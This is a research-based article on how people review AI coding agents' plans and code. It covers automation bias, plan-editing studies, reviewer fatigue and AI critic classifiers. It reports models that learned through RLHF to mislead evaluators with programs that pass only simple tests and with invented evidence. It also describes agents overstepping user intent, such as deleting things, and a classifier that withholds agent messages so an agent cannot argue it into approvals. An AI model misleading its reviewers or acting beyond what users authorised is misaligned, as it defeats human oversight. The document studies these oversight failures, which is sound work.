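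A run of successes has a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI described times when they had accepted its work without much checking. One had checked the output at first, then stopped once it seemed reliably good. Some let low-stakes work through on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an AI model cited an article that didn't exist.

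If a tool has produced 19 sound plans in a row, reviewers have some reason to check the next one less carefully, because it is probably sound too. But they then read the rare wrong plan inattentively as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

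Anchoring is the tendency to agree with a system's answer when people see it before forming their own view. An ordinary approval prompt creates this situation by showing reviewers the model's plan first.

### An experiment with editable plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), by a different team from the one behind AMBIPOM, tested plan editing on everyday errands instead of code. An agent running on GPT-3.5 drafted plans for six tasks and carried them out in a simulated environment. Three of the plans were flawed and three were sound.

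The study split 248 online participants into four groups of about 60 in a 2×2 design. Two groups could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of a plan, and the other two had to use the plan as written. In one group of each pair, participants approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, while in the other the agent ran on its own. Everyone did all six tasks and earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

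These are the results for the two groups whose agent ran on its own. Quality is the researchers' rating of the plan out of 5, and success is the share of correct outcomes.

| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Quality, unedited → edited | Success, unedited → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy euros and sell dollars | Puts both transactions in one step, but the agent carries out only one action per step | 2.0 → 2.3 | 0 → 0.10 |
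| 2. Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 3.0 → 2.9 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| 3. Book a television repair | An extra last step that matches none of the agent's possible actions | 3.0 → 2.7 | 0.44 → 0.36 |
| 4. Set weekday alarms | None | 5.0 → 4.3 | 0.95 → 0.75 |
| 5. Book a return flight | None | 5.0 → 4.6 | 0.98 → 0.92 |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | None | 5.0 → 4.7 | 0.06 → 0.03 |

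Editing lowered the plans' average quality over the six tasks from 3.8 to 3.6 when the agent ran on its own and to 3.7 when people checked each action, a small but statistically significant drop. Only the currency plan improved. Even there, about nine in ten people who could edit the plan got a wrong result, although a tutorial had explained that each main step produces a single action.

Editing most clearly damaged the alarm plan. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, but with Thursday's moved to 8:00 in the evening. The plan correctly set all five alarms, cancelled Thursday's and set the evening one. When He and colleagues excluded the plans that editing had worsened, success was 0.94, almost the same as without editing, so harmful edits account for nearly all of the loss.

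The paper doesn't report which edits did the damage. Participants may have thought the cancellation was unnecessary and deleted it, which would leave Thursday with two alarms. Across the study, participants used the delete command 394 times, more than the commands for adding steps (183) and splitting them (126) combined.

The trip to Japan failed even though its plan was sound, because the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Plan review couldn't catch this error, just as it couldn't catch the shop's faulty join. Checking each action raised success to 0.23 with an unedited plan and 0.22 with an edited one.

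Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit, on average 13% distrusted the flawed plans and 13% distrusted the sound ones, so their distrust didn't indicate which plans had flaws. Trusting the credit card plan was not unreasonable, though, since it usually worked anyway. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people think critically, much as debugging does. Editing didn't align trust with plan quality on any task, and it made the match worse on the alarm task.

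The study is limited as evidence about code. The flaws in the plans mostly concerned how the agent worked, which participants had only just learned, whereas the shop's manager knows her own orders well and may be better at spotting a wrong rule about them. The errands were also made up, and all three flawed plans belonged to tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the study can't separate the effect of the flaw from that of the task. He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which probably makes editing look slightly safer than it was.

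### How many plans must be wrong for editing to pay

Whether editing helps overall depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. Let q be the share of plans that are flawed. Let g be the gain from editing, meaning how much it raises the success rate on flawed plans, and let d be the damage, meaning how much it lowers the success rate on sound ones. The overall change in the success rate is

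q × g − (1 − q) × d

Editing breaks even when the gain and the damage cancel out, so that q × g = (1 − q) × d. Solving for q gives

q = d / (g + d)

On the currency task, editing raised the success rate from 0 to 0.10, so g is 0.10. On the alarm task, it cut the success rate from 0.95 to 0.75, so d is 0.20. The break-even share is 0.20 / 0.30, or two thirds. With these figures, editing would raise the overall success rate only if more than two thirds of the plans were flawed.

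This figure is illustrative, because it comes from two hand-picked tasks. Across all six tasks, when the agent ran on its own, editing lowered average success on the flawed plans too, from 0.41 to 0.37, so no share of flawed plans would make editing worthwhile. In the groups that also checked each action, editing raised success on flawed plans from 0.38 to 0.47 and lowered it on sound ones from 0.68 to 0.65, so editing would break even if about a quarter of plans were flawed. Chance could have produced most of the differences behind these averages, so the study doesn't establish the true break-even share.

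The formula is more useful for showing what happens as models improve. In the AMBIPOM research, GPT-5-mini wrote only 5 faulty plans out of 200. At that rate, editing does more good than harm only if d is smaller than g / 39. Even reviewers who rescued every faulty plan would have to damage fewer than one sound plan in 39. If they rescued 26%, the catch rate in the invented example at the start, the limit would be about one in 150.

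A team may still want review at such rates, because the formula weights all failures equally and some, such as a wrong bank transfer, are worse than others, such as a wrong alarm. If catching one error is worth ten times as much as avoiding one harmful edit, g is multiplied by ten and the break-even share falls. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time.

### Where checks break down

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment to trace, step by step, how people miss errors in finished code rather than in plans. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed the automatic checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that the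 automatic checks covered only basic functionality.

Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

One task was to total the charges on gym members' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

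Dissanayake and colleagues sorted the 71 cases by how far the participant's checking got:

| Stage reached | Cases | Defects missed before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 | – |
| The participant checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 | 6 |
| The check targeted a risk in the task's requirements | 40 | 23 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
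| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without a targeted check.

Participants did some checking of their own more than 90% of the time, so laziness explains few of the misses. The largest group of misses, 23 of the 43, came from generic checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Once a check had the right target, each later stage succeeded about 87% of the time, but in five cases participants had the evidence in front of them and didn't see what it meant.

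Participants' success depended heavily on the kind of defect. They resolved 9 of 12 refund errors, but only 1 of 12 errors in a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into one. Their average confidence was above 4 on both tasks. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Kaufman and Murali found no such advantage for experience when programmers judged formal conditions.

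Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower reading catches more defects. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught.

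A reviewer who has only a plan faces the same obstacle with fewer tools. The shop's manager can't run the plan on a test order. Rereading the four steps more carefully is like rerunning the supplied example, and it may not help her find the problem.

### How long vigilance lasts

A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had written one correct program in between.

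The second figure, 9%, comes from only six people, and the two groups faced a different mix of tasks. It is also suspiciously low, because participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, and the rate should have returned to near that level if their vigilance had merely worn off. The researchers call the result suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, a team can't count on one bad plan to keep its reviewers alert for the rest of the week.

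Learning about their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in that round and 18 of 35 in the next. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant received the feedback. One participant concluded that the tasks must contain traps, which is less useful to know at work than in an experiment. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

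### When training rewards approval

The researchers chose the errors in each of these experiments. A model's training can also affect how easy its errors are to see. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, the training may reward answers that only look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small models of about seven billion parameters. In a pilot study, students judging programs usually tried two or three simple tests on each. The researchers therefore rewarded a coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, even if it failed others. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program from before or after the training. They approved 14.3 percentage points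 more of the programs written after training, although these were hardly more likely to be correct. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. The trained model's code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

A second experiment may be closer to plan review, because people judged prose. A model chose an answer to a question about a long text and argued for it. After the model was trained on a reward that imitated human judgements, evaluators accepted its wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

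These results date from 2024, and the coding reward was a deliberately weak stand-in for human judgement. They show how a model can learn to mislead its reviewers without anyone intending it, but they don't measure how much today's coding agents do so. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents could also learn to mislead reviewers if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success. A tired reviewer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim, and training on those approvals would produce more such plans. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure this effect.

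### Which remedies might help

Skitka found that telling people to check, the simplest remedy, doesn't work. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and some had been told in training that they must verify each one. Neither measure reduced errors of either kind. Adding a second crew member didn't either, although that person also had multiplication problems to solve. A line such as "Please review this plan carefully" and a second approval from a busy colleague are much like the measures tested here.

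Explaining automation bias did help with one kind of error. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. People can apparently learn to doubt an instruction, but they have nothing to doubt when the system doesn't mention a problem. Such training would be more likely to help plan reviewers catch the cancelled orders than the time zone.

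Cognitive forcing goes further by making people think before they see or accept an answer. Mitchell and colleagues list several versions. Reviewers can record their own view before the tool shows its recommendation, which guards against anchoring. They can choose whether and when to see the answer. At an important approval, the tool can prompt reviewers to state the assumption the approval rests on, or offer alternatives instead of a single plan to accept or reject.

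In the shop, the tool might ask the manager which orders to count before it shows her the plan. If she writes "everything except cancelled orders" and the plan's first step includes them, she can see that the step contradicts her answer. This is much easier than finding the fault in a plausible sentence. But it works only for points that she or the tool raises, so the time zone would probably go unnoticed again. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

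Making people work on a plan is not enough to improve it. In a study by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans changed at least one, but most of their effort didn't go where it was needed, and some of it did harm. A useful prompt would direct the reviewer to a particular decision.

Partial explanations are one way to do this. They leave out part of the reasoning so that the person has to complete it, and Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to reduce overreliance on AI advice in decision-making. A plan for the shop could say "Take last month's orders with these statuses" and leave the manager to tick paid, pending or cancelled. It is unclear whether the method carries over from single decisions to plans with many steps. Someone also has to choose which parts to leave out, and a model that hasn't identified the time zone as a decision won't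 leave a blank for it. Blanks could also add errors, because a manager might tick the wrong box where the model would have chosen correctly. That would damage a sound plan and raise d in the break-even formula.

Coding tools could also explain what passing checks establish and point out the requirements that no check has covered, as Dissanayake and colleagues propose. They didn't test the idea, but their experiment contained a weak version of it. Every participant knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, yet they still missed most of the silent defects. Some assumed that the code was right, like the developers who told interviewers that they took passing tests as proof. A general warning leaves people to find the gap themselves, and most of their checks went wrong at that step. A specific warning, such as "No check has covered refunds", would show them where to look.

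For plans, the equivalent is a short list of open points, such as "This plan doesn't specify a time zone" or "I haven't looked at which order statuses the database uses". Such a list would help with errors of omission, which training and verification prompts did not reduce. But it would also miss some points, and a reviewer might take a short list to mean that everything else was safe.

To reduce harmful edits, a tool can show the agent's predicted action beside each step of the plan, as He et al. suggest. On the currency task, users would have seen a single transaction next to a step that called for two. On the alarm task, anyone who deleted the cancellation would have seen two alarms left on Thursday. One participant wanted to go back to the plan after a trial run, which the study's software didn't allow. Either feature would let people edit the plan knowing what the agent would do with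 it, which they couldn't see in the study.

Teams can also measure how well their own reviewers do. Mitchell and colleagues describe planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. They caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes. The team would also have to remove the planted error before the agent started work. If it also recorded what reviewers did to plans it knew to be sound, it could estimate both g and d and work out whether its own model is wrong often enough for editing to do more good than harm.

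## What repeated review costs and how to ask for less of it

A reviewer who catches most errors in the first plan of the day may catch fewer in the twentieth. People tend to call this fatigue, a word that covers several problems that need different remedies.

Vigilance declines when someone watches for rare events over a long period, and a break can help. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt that keeps appearing. It depends on how many prompts people have seen, so a user may still press "approve" out of habit after a break. Mental workload is the effort a review takes, and it can be high even on the first plan. Plans may also arrive faster than anyone can read them, in which case even a rested and attentive reviewer will fall behind.

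### When plans outgrow reading time

If a team's agents produce 20 plans an hour and each plan takes four minutes to read, a single reviewer can read only 15 of them in that hour. The other five add to a backlog that reaches 40 plans after eight hours. To keep up, she would have to cut her reading time to three minutes per plan or leave a quarter of the plans unread.

The queue becomes a problem even before the reviewer runs out of time, because plans arrive unevenly. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with one reviewer, random arrivals and variable reading times, the average wait before she starts on a plan is

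W = ρ / (μ − λ), where ρ = λ / μ

Here λ is the number of plans that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can read per hour, which is 15 in this example. If 12 plans arrive per hour, each waits an average of 16 minutes. At 14 per hour the average wait is 56 minutes, and at 15 or more the backlog in the model keeps growing, so there is no stable average. An agent can't start on the code while its plan waits, so the reviewer is under pressure to approve quickly well before her time is full.

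Careful reviewers also create more reading for themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. If every rejected plan came back as a new draft with the same chance of rejection, 20 requests would lead to about 33 plans (20 / 0.61) and 131 minutes of reading. The actual reading time would probably be lower, since a second draft is quicker to read and some users abandon the task. Remedies that slow reviewers down, such as cognitive forcing, also leave more plans waiting for review.

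Developers already describe this kind of pressure. An article on LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports that researchers saw engineers running several agents in parallel with a growing number of open tasks, while colleagues outside technical teams asked them to review AI-written code. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from a Google research programme on software delivery, describes an imbalance in code review, where an author can generate a huge change quickly but the reviewer still has to check every line.

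### What approval rates show about habit

Claude Code's permission prompts are the best source of data on habituation because users see so many of them. Users approve 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later announcement. Anthropic takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who blocked only that one would approve 99%, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. An approval rate of 97% would then mean that users refuse more commands than safety requires. Users presumably refuse some safe commands for other reasons, such as the command being unhelpful.

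Better evidence comes from an experiment by Anthropic. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

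The drop fits habituation, but it could also reflect declining vigilance, since testers who had seen more prompts had also been working longer. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who didn't. Repetition can't fully explain the approvals, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. The company used the announcement to argue for replacing these prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in the result.

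Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans appear less often, and they concern what the user wants, which the user knows more about than the side effects of a shell command. People who choose plan mode may also expect to go through several drafts. The 39% rejection rate strongly suggests that users don't approve plans by reflex, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. They might start approving by reflex if a tool asked them to approve a plan before every small edit.

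Some people respond to frequent prompts by turning them off, and the tool can then run an important command without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

### How much effort checking takes

Most studies of planning tools measure workload with a questionnaire after the task. The lower workload reported for NeuroSync, for example, comes from participants' own ratings, which can miss effort that people don't notice.

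White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured workload during the task as well. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the participant pressed a button worn on a finger. The more attention the main task takes, the slower people respond. Twenty computer science students read six short Java programs and could use the chatbot Gemini for three of the programs. Their reactions were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, even after the researchers removed the periods when students were typing, but the students rated their workload the same in both conditions. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz that followed, when nobody could use the chatbot. They understood the code no better with the chatbot, although most scores were too high to leave much room for improvement.

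The students had to switch between a chatbot and a program, which is probably more distracting than reading a single plan. Even so, their ratings are a reason not to assume that a review that felt easy took little effort.

The effort also builds up over a series of tasks. CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*, a paper by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang (2026), describes an experiment with 60 participants and three Python tasks. The researchers compared inline suggestions, a chat interface, structured prompting and no AI, and used the same model behind all three AI interfaces so that any difference between them came from the interface. AI help lowered workload, sped up the work and improved correctness, with trade-offs between the interfaces. But it also left people with output to check and repair, and the researchers built an index to measure this burden. The verification-load index combines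 five things that software can record:

- failures
- the time until the code first compiles
- churn, meaning code that people write and then change again
- pauses
- switches between activities

The index "partially mediates" the increase in stress and fatigue from task to task. In a mediation analysis, researchers divide an overall effect into a part that runs through a measured variable and a remainder:

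total effect = a × b + c′

Here a is how much the index rises from one task to the next, b is how much fatigue rises with each point on the index, and c′ is the rise in fatigue that the index doesn't account for. Suppose, with invented figures, that fatigue rises by 1 point per task, the index rises by 2 points per task, and fatigue rises by 0.2 points with each point on the index. The index then accounts for 0.4 points of the rise in fatigue (2 × 0.2), and the remaining 0.6 is c′. With full mediation, c′ would be zero. "Partially" means only that both parts are present, so it doesn't indicate which is larger.

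The study also doesn't establish cause and effect. Tired people pause more and make more mistakes, so fatigue could raise the index, or what the index measures could cause fatigue. The study took place mostly in a single session and excluded work on a larger codebase. Its index would need changes for plan review because a plan doesn't compile. A tool could instead count how often reviewers reopen a plan, reverse their own edits or leave to look something up.

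In the controlled part of *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), developers reported a lower workload with either code suggestions or a chat assistant than without AI, but not with both together. When participants documented 445 of their own work tasks, they rated the workload higher for the 120 that involved AI. They may have used AI for the harder tasks, which would produce the same pattern even if AI made each task easier.

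Responsibility for the result can make review more work. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt accountable for the AI's output and so checked it line by line. The same engineer felt pressure to do more because AI made more possible, and for someone in this position, a faster agent means more checking.

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, asking whether AI made them spend more or less time on each of six tasks. The balance shifted from creation (designing, writing and refactoring code) towards verification (reviewing, testing and debugging). The gap between the two groups of tasks widened from 0.26 to 0.53 on a five-point scale (p = 0.006).

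Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. They argue that the usual categories miss much of this work, because an engineer who decides whether to accept a suggestion may not think of that as "code review". Plan review combines all three activities before the code exists.

The share of engineers who said AI had worsened at least one aspect of their experience rose from 14% to 27%. The aspects were mental effort, the speed and usefulness of feedback, and the ability to concentrate without interruption. Average ratings for mental effort and concentration fell slightly, but chance could explain both declines. On average, engineers still rated both as better with AI than without. In each survey, 84% said AI had made them more productive.

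The survey therefore shows that engineers' work shifted towards checking, but it is weak evidence that checking wore them out. It relied on engineers' own impressions and included only people who still used the tools. It also predates current coding agents, and 82% of participants changed their combination of tools between the two surveys.

### Asking only about consequential decisions

A tool can ask for less review by picking out the decisions that matter most. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a code completion assistant. The assistant works on code as the model writes it, so this isn't strictly plan review, but a planning tool could choose its questions in a similar way.

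For each token in a completion, HILDE takes the other tokens to which the model gave a high probability and has the model continue each one to the end of the line. A second model then classifies each change as significant, minor or incorrect and scores its importance from 0 to 1. HILDE highlights only a handful of tokens. When the user clicks on one, the tool lists the alternatives with a short explanation of each. If the user picks an alternative, the model rewrites the code that follows.

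The importance score is there because a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what matters. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each option. In the shop's query, the model might give a plain `JOIN` a probability of 90% and a `LEFT JOIN` 10%, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. If it is choosing between four equally likely names for a column in the report, the entropy is 2 bits. Highlighting by entropy would draw the manager's attention to the column name and away from the choice that drops her guest buyers. Anaya González and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting uncertain code gave programmers no advantage. HILDE adjusts the probabilities by importance, so a significant alternative can trigger a highlight even when the model is fairly sure of its choice.

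Eighteen people, 16 of them students, each did two security-related tasks with HILDE and two with a baseline that used the same model and offered up to five complete versions of the code. The researchers didn't tell them to focus on security. Participants left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities in their code with HILDE and 3.89 with the baseline, a 31% reduction (p = 0.01). They also made 42 deliberate security repairs, 71% of them with HILDE.

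These gains took time, as participants spent an average of 76 seconds considering a suggestion from HILDE before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds for the baseline. Tasks took 515 seconds with HILDE and 396 with the baseline, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Participants reported about the same workload with both tools, but some found the extra options distracting. The study supports directing people to particular decisions, but nobody in it read a full plan, so it can't show that HILDE takes less effort than plan review.

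More than two thirds of the vulnerabilities remained, including one that no HILDE user fixed. In that task, the program had to refuse any file outside a permitted directory, but an attacker could get around the check with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. HILDE users often chose a function that improved the check, but none chose `realpath`, which follows such links to the real file. One participant fixed the problem while using the baseline, after consulting documentation outside the tool. A reviewer who considers only highlighted decisions can easily assume that a better option solves the whole problem.

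Like TiCoder, HILDE can raise a question only when the model's likely answers differ, so the shop's manager might never get a choice of time zone. The researchers had tuned HILDE to look for security decisions and picked tasks where the model was likely to write insecure code. A general planning tool would have to identify important decisions without its designers knowing what kind of error to expect.

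### Clarifying questions in place of a full plan

Asking clarifying questions instead of presenting a plan cuts the reading further. The agent could ask the shop's manager, "Should the report include buyers without an account?" and start on the code after she answered.

TiCoder's tests are questions of this sort. Fakhoury and colleagues found that the pass-or-fail version reduced mental demand, effort and stress. They suggest this was because participants had fewer programs to evaluate and a concrete test made the code easier to reason about. But they compared the questions with choosing from five unfiltered programs, and reading one short plan may be much easier than that.

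How much time this could save depends on the number of questions. If each takes 20 seconds, three questions for each of the 20 requests in the queue would take 20 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for full plans. Seven questions per request, the median number of open points in Mitsui's test, would take about 47 minutes. These times assume that the manager can answer immediately. A question she has to discuss with a colleague could take longer than reading a plan.

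Users don't review what the agent decides without asking, and in Richter and Papadakis's simulation the tool often settled on a wrong program without asking any questions. A plan at least gives the reader a chance to notice an assumption that the model wouldn't have asked about.

The manager also can't tell from her own answer how the agent understood it. She might say "leave out cancellations", meaning cancelled orders, and the agent might remove every customer who had ever cancelled an order. If the agent restated her answers in two lines, as the rules it will apply, she could catch this misunderstanding and still have much less to read than a full plan.

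### Smaller tasks

Giving the agent less to do at a time also makes each review easier. An interviewee in Stack Overflow's *coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue* (2026) describes senior developers giving agents more context and then making smaller changes. One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's survey found it useful to split work into small modules and connect them at the end. Neither account shows that people who split their tasks miss fewer errors. Users of Stepwise found each piece easier to check but did not perform measurably better.

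Splitting tasks does not by itself shorten the review queue. If a four-minute plan becomes four one-minute plans, the total reading time stays the same, but it rises to six minutes if the reviewer needs half a minute to recall the context each time. The 20 plans an hour then become 80, and their total reading time grows from 80 minutes to 120. Smaller tasks therefore make each review shorter but add more prompts, which could encourage habitual approval.

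They also leave the connections between tasks unreviewed. For the shop, one task might calculate an average for each email address, and another might match email addresses to names in the accounts table. Each plan looks complete, but the guest buyers disappear when the program combines the results, so someone has to review the whole report as well as its parts.

### Ranking by risk

Reviewers can instead concentrate on the work that could do the most harm. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode ranks actions this way. It reads and searches files without a check, and it edits files inside the project folder without one because users can inspect and undo those edits through version control. A classifier model checks most other actions, including many shell commands and any changes outside the project, and decides whether to block them.

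This ranking is based on how much damage an action could do and whether the user can reverse it, not on whether the code is correct, so the shop's faulty query would pass. A ranking for plans would need different criteria, such as whether the program handles payments, deletes records or affects other teams. The shop's report would still rank low because it only reads data, even if the manager later used its figures to decide which customers get a discount.

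Whether selective review catches more errors depends on how good the ranking is. Let r be the share of wrong plans that the ranking sends to the reviewer. Let s be the share of errors she notices when she reads a few plans slowly, and f the share she notices when she reads all of them fast. If edits and code follow equally well in both cases, selective review catches more when

r × s > f, or r > f / s

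Suppose she notices 60% of errors when she reads slowly and 40% when she hurries. Reading a selection of the 20 plans slowly will then catch more errors than hurrying through all of them only if the ranking selects more than two thirds of the wrong ones. In 40 minutes she could read five plans for eight minutes each, but a random five would contain only a quarter of the wrong plans on average, so she would catch 15% of the errors instead of 40%.

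A team can't estimate r from the plans that reach the reviewer, because the flawed plans that the ranking missed aren't among them. It would have to read a random sample of low-ranked plans from time to time. Reading even one an hour would gradually show what kinds of error the ranking misses.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that looks for errors in another model's work. It can replace the human reviewer or point the reviewer to likely problems. Auto mode's classifier replaces the reviewer, so it provides only indirect evidence of whether critics help people.

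The classifier was much better than people at blocking clearly dangerous commands. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the commands (89%). According to Anthropic, it blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so the human check would have added less than one percentage point.

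An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, such as by deleting something it judged to be in the way. The classifier let 17% of them through. The true rate could be higher, because the test included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

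A critic of plans would have the same problem. It might detect that the shop's plan counts cancelled orders, but it can't determine whether the manager wants that unless she has told it. Asking her would be better than approving or rejecting the plan for her.

False alarms also matter, because a critic that constantly flags actions becomes another prompt to click through. Anthropic's classifier therefore uses a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter flags. In tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rose to the 17% above.

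Suppose that ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, an invented figure. The filter alone would catch about nine but raise about 850 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 92 would be real. The full system would catch about eight and raise 40 false alarms, so one in six would be real. The filter catches slightly more, but if a person had to look at every alarm, the full system might well prevent more harm. The AI reviewer in Abdo and Brom's workflow objected almost every time, which gives people little reason to treat any one objection as urgent.

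Anthropic also removes the agent's messages before the classifier sees the record, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When the company tested a version that included those messages and the results of the agent's actions, performance fell. This protection is harder to apply to plans, because the agent writes the plan. A critic could still judge the plan against the user's request and the project's files without reading the agent's arguments for it.

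A person assisted by a critic may pay less attention than before to whatever the critic doesn't flag. The highlighted passages in verifiable literate programming have the same weakness.

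## Whether the code follows the approved plan

Even if a reviewer corrects every error in a plan, the resulting program can still contain them. The agent bases each action on everything in its input, including the approved plan, file contents, error messages and its own earlier steps. The plan makes up a smaller share of that input as the work goes on, so its influence may weaken over a long task. This would lower plan compliance, the last factor in the catch rate.

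### Five kinds of departure

Suppose the shop's manager has corrected her plan, and it now reads:

1. Convert the order times to New York time.
2. Take the orders placed last month, except cancelled ones.
3. Group the orders by the buyer's email address.
4. For each buyer, add up the order values after discounts and divide by the number of orders.
5. Look up each buyer's name in the accounts table. Keep buyers who have no account, and show their email address.

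The agent can depart from this plan in several ways:

- **It skips a step.** The agent leaves out the conversion, and the report uses UTC after all.
- **It changes the order.** The agent picks October's orders by their stored times and converts the times afterwards. The program contains every step, but the order from 9 p.m. on 31 October is still missing.
- **It adds work.** The agent also removes orders under $1 because they look like tests, which raises the average of anyone who used a voucher to get something almost free.
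- **It reads a step differently.** The agent takes "last month" to mean the previous 30 days.
- **It revises the plan after an obstacle.** The database's time zone function doesn't work, so the agent subtracts five hours from every stored time. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter but only four in October, so the report loses orders from the first hour of October and gains orders from the first hour of November.

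All five departures would leave silent defects in the report.

### Measuring compliance by phase

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, followed its plan while trying to fix real bugs. The agent was tested with the models GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The plan is part of the model's standing instructions, but the software doesn't enforce it.

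The main experiment tested eight settings on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. One setting used the standard plan and another used no plan. The other six removed the reproduction phase, removed validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a summary of changes, moved the patch before reproduction, or repeated the plan every five steps. The paper's abstract gives the total as 16,991 runs and its conclusion gives 21,120, probably because the larger figure includes repeats.

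Software labelled each action with its phase, and three formulas compared the result with the plan:

phase compliance = planned phases that occur / planned phases

order compliance = longest series of planned phases that first occur in the right order / planned phases

phase fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + other kinds of phase that occur)

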